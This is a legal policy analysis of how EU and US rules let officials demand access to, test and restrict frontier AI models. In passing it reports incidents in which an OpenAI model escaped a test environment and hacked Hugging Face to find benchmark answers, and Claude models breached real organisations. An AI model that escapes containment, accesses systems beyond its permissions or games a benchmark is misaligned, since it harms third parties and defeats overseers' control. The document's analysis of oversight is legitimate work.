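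"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, since the panel does not have to show that harm is likely. But the risk must be specific, so a general worry about powerful models would not be enough. The alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

The procedure for an alert is more demanding than the standard of suspicion. Under the Commission's rules for the scientific panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of members, or 31 of the 60, must support an alert. The AI Office has two weeks from when the alert is complete to decide whether to act, and it may ask for more information before that period begins. It can also close the alert without acting.

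The panel faces a version of the circularity problem, because developers hold most of the evidence. It can gather information on its own initiative and hold hearings. It can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, if a third of its members agree and it explains why it needs the documents to do its work. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse. The panel therefore depends on the office for some of the evidence it would need to alert the office.

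Other people can report concerns without a vote. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the developer has broken the rules. A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office a factual basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer's staff and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox. The AI Office's general complaints form does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An outside researcher who discovers a dangerous capability therefore has no formal complaint procedure designed for this.

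### Asking for documents

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that developers must keep, and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", even if it has received no warning and has no suspicion. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

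This power partly solves the circularity problem. The EPA has often had to argue for a test without knowing what a company's own scientists had found, but the AI Office can ask for a developer's test results before deciding whether it has reason to run its own tests. The value of those results depends on how thorough and candid the developer has been.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto. The office can act on either of two grounds.

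The first ground is to assess whether a developer is complying with the act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". It covers any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, but the AI Office must ask for information before it can test. A vague reply from the developer may lead to an evaluation.

It is less clear whether the office can evaluate a model when the developer has sent a complete set of favourable results that the office cannot check. If "insufficient" means incomplete, a developer could prevent an evaluation by answering every question. It seems better to read the word as "insufficient to judge compliance", so that unverifiable results could justify an evaluation. The purpose of the evaluation is to assess compliance, and a full set of documents may still leave that in doubt.

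The second ground for an evaluation is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". It applies only to models already in the systemic-risk category, and the AI Office does not have to request documents first.

An alert is almost certainly not a precondition on this ground, and it is not sufficient either, since the AI Office is free to close it. The words "in particular" make an alert the leading example of when the office might investigate, without excluding others. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so legislators did not expect it to wait for the panel at every step. The main counterargument is that *Recital 163*, in the act's preamble, describes alerts as something that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but this does not rule out an investigation that starts in another way.

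If this reading is right, the threshold for testing the largest models is very low on paper. A model can enter the systemic-risk category because of its training compute alone, and the AI Office can then investigate it without evidence that it is dangerous. The exposure route in American chemicals law is similar, except that the EPA must also find that existing data are inadequate. Article 92 also lacks REACH's three conditions for requesting extra tests.

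That could change if a developer takes the Commission to court. ECHA's Board of Appeal derived the three conditions partly from the principle of proportionality, which also binds the Commission when it enforces the AI Act. Judges might require the Commission to show why a particular evaluation is worth the intrusion. An alert would help the Commission in such a case by showing that a majority of independent experts had identified a specific risk.

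### What the Commission must state, and what it can demand

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The duty to give reasons is the main restraint on the Commission at this step, since the developer needs to know the reasons to challenge the request.

Article 92 requires the Commission to explain its request to the developer but not to publish it, whereas the EPA must justify its test orders in public. Keeping the request private makes sense for tests that might reveal how to misuse a model, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the Commission had good grounds.

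The Commission set detailed rules for access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and can set minimum speed and capacity. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

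Restricted access can hide much of what a model can do, as AISI's cyber tests with small token budgets showed. A developer that offered only its public product, with ordinary usage limits, would probably break the rule against constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

Chemicals companies usually run and pay for the tests that an authority orders, whereas under Article 92 the AI Office or its appointed experts do the testing and the developer must provide access. The 2026 amending law lets the office recover the cost of its supervision from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but Articles 88 to 94 give it no such power for models. Because the EU bears the cost of testing, it has some reason to choose carefully which models to test, whatever grounds the law requires.

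The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or choose other experts through an open call. It must take into account any contracts the experts have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the expert is unsuitable.

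A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It could instead challenge the decision in the EU courts, but unlike an appeal to ECHA's Board, a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the demand. The developer would have to ask the judges for a suspension. BASF Grenzach asked for one in the triclosan case and was refused.

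### From a test result to a measure

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. This is a higher standard than the panel's "reason to suspect". The Commission has to meet it with evidence from its own evaluation, though developers' test results and incident reports may help it decide to evaluate.

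The other measures are drafted oddly. The Commission may require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but the provision does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model if this is "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not expressly call for an evaluation first. It would be strange if the Commission needed stronger evidence to ask for a new safeguard than to take a model off the market, so a court would probably expect more evidence than the wording requires.

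The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law grants to companies facing product safety checks. Before acting, the Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and, except in urgent cases, give the developer at least ten working days to respond. If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it must first send preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the rest of the file without redactions, under conditions the Commission sets. The Commission must prove the breach.

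The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and make a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the act. Evidence that a model is dangerous would therefore not formally be enough, but it would often suggest a breach, since Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

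### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Legislators left a year between the start of developers' duties, in August 2025, and the start of the Commission's powers. The Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts in the meantime, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it appointed the panel only two months before its powers began. Models on sale before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

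The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Articles 88 to 94 unchanged. It also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. These include the power to inspect the company's premises. The office may therefore be able to enter the premises of a company that makes such a chatbot, though Articles 88 to 94 give it no such power over the company as a model developer.

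The first test of the new powers came from incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a benchmark. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

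On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The questions covered security, independent outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, copyright and missing summaries of training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

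The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 obliges model developers to reply.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's newsletter. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

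There was no public sign by then of a qualified alert or an Article 92 evaluation. The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing, because it submits alerts through a secure channel and the Commission's rules do not expressly require alerts to be published. Limited capacity may also explain the lack of evaluations. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

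The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may also show how far the act applies to unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and these incidents happened during internal tests. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. If that argument fails, the AI Office could have difficulty demanding access to an unreleased model, even one that has attacked someone else's computers.

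## American bills and state laws: routine assessment and extra testing on cause

American officials have no general power like the European Commission's to demand access to an AI model and test it. Three states have enacted laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, but these rely on what developers publish and report. The federal government reviews new models only when developers volunteer them. Bills in Congress would go further. The most detailed would make independent assessment routine for the largest developers and let an official require extra assessments.

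### State laws: disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in its amended form, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three very similar in scope and substance. Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents. None of the three laws expressly authorizes officials to order a test of a model.

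Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

An audit of this kind checks whether a company has followed its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that promised few tests could therefore pass by running few. If a company's framework commits it to retest a model after a serious incident, the attorney general can presumably enforce that commitment, so each developer in effect decides what will require it to test again. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act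 after months of negotiations that, the center says, industry heavily influenced.

Incident reports may give state officials good grounds for concern. The EPA could require a test of a chemical on such grounds, but California officials have no equivalent power over AI models. The state can sue a developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but this doesn't help if the developer has done neither.

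### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. The agencies must develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

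This threshold depends on a measured ability, so it is closer to the danger that worries officials than a count of computing power is. But officials can measure the ability only if the developer lets them, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers the classified benchmarks and the review window significant institutions. A later law could make the existing review compulsory.

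The government already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These agreements have the same weakness as the EPA's voluntary programme for high-volume chemicals, because a developer with a worrying model can decline to take part.

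### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. It has three tiers of developers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Placement in the two higher tiers depends on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

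| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

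The count of operations includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This partly closes a gap that Anderljung and colleagues identified, in which someone else further trains an openly released model.

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but may not lower them. The bill requires the official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, thresholds that the official can only raise will increasingly miss dangerous models. The ban on lowering them does protect smaller companies from a sudden extension of the rules, and Congress could lower the thresholds itself.

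A company's size also determines whether it faces the most demanding scrutiny. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would not have to hire an IVO, however alarming its model. It would still need an annual audit, but, like the one in Illinois, this would mainly check whether the company had followed its own framework.

### What an IVO would assess every six months

In an "assessment" under the bill, an IVO reviews the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. This is broader than a dangerous-capability evaluation and need not include one. The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

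A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An IVO could approve a model with some catastrophic risk if it thought the benefits were large enough. The EPA, by contrast, must ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable.

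The bill has no standard list of tests like the one in REACH. An organisation that wants a licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary may license it only after finding every element of its plan adequate. This moves some of the choice of tests from the developer to the IVO. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include particular tests.

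Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that they reasonably need. If a developer materially limits that access, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. Refusal could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The duties also cover models that a company uses only internally, whereas it is unclear how far the EU's evaluation power covers unreleased models.

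The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe its actual or planned response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to state whether that response is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report.

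None of this delays a release. Under section 5, a model stays available by default while the IVO works, and a company could release a model and replace it with another between two reports. A developer would have to publish its own risk assessments when it releases a new model, so the public and the Under Secretary would have some information about it from the start.

The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to do the work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry.

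### Section 5(h): requiring an extra assessment

Section 5(h) contains the bill's closest equivalent to a testing trigger. "At any time", the Under Secretary may require a very large developer to obtain an ad hoc assessment, or require an IVO to submit a report. The Under Secretary must determine that this is "necessary" for one of three purposes:

- to reproduce or validate the findings of an assessment
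- to evaluate whether the developer has carried out recommended corrections
- to monitor significant changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification"

None of these purposes requires a finding that a model may be dangerous. Validating findings is probably the broadest, because the Under Secretary could use it to check a report that seemed suspiciously favourable or to make a spot check. It also avoids the uncertainty in Article 92 of the EU AI Act over results that are complete but that the AI Office cannot verify. But this purpose presupposes an earlier assessment, so it could not justify the first one.

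The wording on changes in risk is ambiguous, but monitoring seems to include finding out whether the risk has changed. The Under Secretary may act "at any time", and the word "including" makes incidents and modifications only examples of when to act. EU legislators used "in particular" in much the same way for the scientific panel's alerts. A developer might argue that the Under Secretary must first identify a significant change before there is anything to monitor. Under that interpretation, the provision would require modest grounds for concern.

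The bill's definition of a substantial modification is circular. It covers a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as the release of its weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so deciding whether a change is substantial requires already knowing whether it needs an assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The circularity matters little in section 5(h), where a modification is only an example, but more in section 4, where a modification determines whether a developer has to publish a new report.

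Congress also used the word "necessary" for the EPA's newer testing power, which requires no finding of risk either. But the EPA must justify each order in a public Statement of Need, and it lost the Vinyl Institute case because it explained too little. Section 5(h) imposes no such duty, and it leaves the Under Secretary to decide what is necessary, which gives judges a reason to defer. A court would probably still expect some reasoned link between the request and one of the three purposes.

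The power is narrower than the EPA's in other ways. It applies only to very large developers. An IVO, rather than the Under Secretary's own staff, would test the model, and the section does not expressly let the Under Secretary choose the test. To have the model attack a simulated network with its safeguards off, for instance, the Under Secretary would have to rely on the minimum requirements for assessments or on the IVO's cooperation. The bill also leaves open whether a different IVO must do the work when the purpose is to reproduce an earlier finding, though a repeat by the same organisation would be much weaker evidence.

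The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began in an OpenAI test, shows how the power might work. The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident and makes no exception for tests, though it exempts deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control. The Under Secretary could then have required an assessment at once, without showing that the model was likely to do the same again or that OpenAI had broken any rule.

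### Supplemental reports within seven days

Between regular assessments, an IVO would also have to submit a supplemental report within seven days of determining that a finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid, that its recommended corrections would no longer be adequate, or that something the developer told the Under Secretary after an earlier assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. New information, emergent abilities or changes to the model could prompt such a determination.

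The standard of proof here is higher than for an ad hoc assessment. The deadline starts only once the IVO has reached a conclusion, not when it suspects that its earlier finding might be wrong. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to act earlier, once it has reasonable grounds to doubt its assessment. An IVO that only had doubts could still investigate them, since it has continuing access and sets its own schedule, but the Under Secretary might not hear of them for months.

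A supplemental report must also state whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the IVO determines that a model poses such a risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

### Criticisms of the FRONTIER Act

Supporters mostly praise the decision to license assessors and leave the technical standards out of the statute. Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation argues that this lets the rules change as models and best practices change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework of its kind.

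Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told an audience in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances matters most for weapons, where the best tests may depend on classified knowledge. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but subcontracting does not by itself give anyone a clearance.

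Each developer would also choose its own IVO, and presumably pay it, so an IVO would have some reason to be lenient to keep its client. The bill's main safeguard against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not carry out. This gives an IVO good reason to put its doubts in writing. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune unless an injured person could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

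The most heated objections concern state law. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but it would still bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the new version a mixed review.

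If Congress displaced the state laws and the federal system then stalled for lack of IVOs, developers could face less outside scrutiny than they would under the Illinois law. The bill's separate yearly audit, which does not depend on licensed IVOs, reduces but does not remove this risk.

### The proposals of Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 the two companies published plans for federal law that differ from the FRONTIER Act and from each other. Anthropic's (2026) plan would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and the spending threshold is also lower than the bill's threshold for hiring an IVO. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense,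 because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Under Anthropic's plan, developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish a report on those risks at least every six months. When they released a model that was materially more capable than its predecessors, or had materially weaker safeguards, they would also publish a summary of test results. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator, who would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review of its latest risk report.

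Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and it warns that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for assigning evaluators this way.

The plan does not give an agency the power to order an extra evaluation because of a new concern. The agency could act if a required evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It might then bar the developer from deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation, which would often mean repeating the evaluation.

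One of Anthropic's optional safeguards against overreach, "cabined discretion", would prevent the agency from seeking remedies based on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to single out a company they disliked. But if an employee sent the agency a credible warning between two reports, the agency would have no obvious way to respond until an evaluator confirmed the warning.

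OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving the government a larger role in testing but no power to stop a release. Once CAISI had the staff and expertise, it would evaluate the capabilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release. The law would set thresholds for when a later version needed another evaluation. Developers whose models exceeded certain capability levels would also undergo periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified.

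CAISI could recommend mitigations, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI did not finish within a statutory time limit, the developer could release the model without penalty. American drug law had a similar rule until 1962. The rule stops a slow agency from blocking useful products, but more models go untested if the agency is underfunded.

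The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's plan, contrasts that plan with a rival framework under which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails. OpenAI in effect replies that the country needs several sources of expertise more than a single gatekeeper, and that CAISI should build its competence before it takes on more authority.

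The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks that testing by CAISI, a civilian body, in mostly unclassified ways would keep the process from turning into a licensing regime. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI's preference for CAISI differs from the June order, which put the NSA in charge.

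### How much weight the companies' proposals deserve

Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, and their self-interest is probably strongest where a proposal limits what officials may do. OpenAI's plan would keep release decisions with developers and override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept overriding state laws only if the federal regime were at least as strong as its own framework, but its option of limiting officials' discretion would also protect developers. These parts of the two plans need independent support before a legislature relies on them.

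The proposals deserve more weight where they go against the companies' own interests. Anthropic's lower thresholds would bring in more companies, itself included, and under its proposal evaluators could publish criticism of their clients. OpenAI's mandatory evaluation would turn a voluntary practice into a duty. But these concessions are smaller than they look, because both companies already test their models, and a legal duty would impose the same expense on competitors that do less. On practical questions, such as how much access an evaluator needs, developers know more than almost anyone else, and their proposals are useful evidence.

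The companies' positions have also changed with events. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and said it had not previously supported some of them. It attributed the change to the recent jump in models' abilities. This is plausible, but the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had recently had to explain, may also have influenced it.

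### Bills that would test every covered model

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require testing even if officials had no evidence that a particular model was dangerous. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and a developer could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part.

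The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in November 2026, takes a similar approach. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

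Universal testing removes the circularity problem and treats rival developers alike, so an official cannot use suspicion as a pretext. However, the government must spend as much effort on an unremarkable model as on an alarming one. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, which suggests that testing could quickly become a burden if the threshold stayed where it is.

A test before release can also miss dangers that appear later, when users give a model new tools or get round its safeguards. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill addresses these dangers only through its rule on substantial modifications. A power like section 5(h) would be a useful addition to either bill, because an incident can reveal a danger in a model that nobody has modified.

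### Prospects in the new Congress

The Congress elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the deadline, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

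On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill, which would displace only state laws less protective than the federal rules. The revised text had not appeared by late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set federal minimums that states could exceed.

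Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but it is short of the 60 votes most legislation needs in the Senate and far from the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Committee leaders were also resisting a proposed special House panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject in their own committees.

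President Trump's June order expressly stopped short of mandatory preclearance, so he may find it easier to sign a law based on private assessors and after-the-fact checks than one that lets the NSA hold up a release. A federal floor that states could exceed might lose some industry support. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a December 1 panel that the aim should be a consistent national standard.

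States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and some Republicans are interested too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. It would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect staff who speak up about problems. Like the three existing state laws, it would give officials more information about dangerous models, but these duties alone would not let them order a test.

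## Who must prove what when a model is restricted

A restriction takes a model away from some or all of its users, whereas a test order leaves it in use. A legislature can require different amounts of proof for the two, and has good reasons to.

### Why the two burdens should be separate

If officials order an unnecessary test, the developer loses some money and staff time, but if they wrongly suspend a model, every customer may lose it at once. A single standard of proof would therefore not suit both steps. If it were high, officials would need the result of a test before they could order it, and if it were low, they could take a model off the market on suspicion alone.

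Under both American and European chemicals law, officials need less evidence to require a test than to restrict a substance. The EU AI Act follows the same pattern, since a warning from the scientific panel needs less support than a demand for new safeguards.

Separate burdens of proof for ordering tests and for restricting a model also make evidence easier to get. A developer has good reason to fight a test order in court if it expects the order to bring an automatic suspension, and less to lose by cooperating if restricting the model requires a separate decision.

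If a chemical does its harm over years, officials can test it first and restrict it later, but a model with a serious flaw could help an attacker the same day. The American proposals therefore include ways to act quickly. They differ mainly in whether the government must persuade a judge before or after the model goes offline.

| Design | What the government must show | Who decides first | When a court can step in |
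|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Only after a final order, except on constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Once the order is issued |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk above a harm threshold, from one of three sources | A federal judge | Before any restriction |
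| Anthropic's June framework, strictest options | A listed violation | A court | Before any restriction, except perhaps in an emergency |

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act: restrict first

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House text of July 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The emergency order can cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary can act with or without a referral from an IVO.

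The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent but not the disaster itself, so the threshold may be lower than it sounds. The Secretary could argue that a model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards poses a present risk, even if officials know of no planned attack. A developer would answer that the word "imminent" would then add almost nothing. The courts would have to settle the question.

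The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, not a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally notify the developer, hear its views and give it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must give written reasons and promptly afterwards offer the developer that chance.

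The developer then has ten days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The phrase probably sets a lower standard than "more likely than not", especially as the Secretary has to support a claim about risk rather than a prediction of harm.

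The duty to hand over the evidence would prevent a repeat of the Vinyl Institute case, in which the EPA kept some of its reasons in an internal spreadsheet until the companies sued. However, the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges the evidence for it.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could have a decision by about day 31. Unless the Secretary then issued a final order, the restriction on its model would end about a week later. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

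A final order requires a written finding that gives the factual basis and the principal reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary therefore has an incentive not to publish any methods, because doing so means having more to prove. A duty to publish them would remove that incentive.

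Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. An EPA rule requiring a chemical test must be supported by "substantial evidence". On paper, a court would therefore review an order to stop a frontier model less strictly than a chemical testing rule, although one would expect the more drastic step to get the stricter review.

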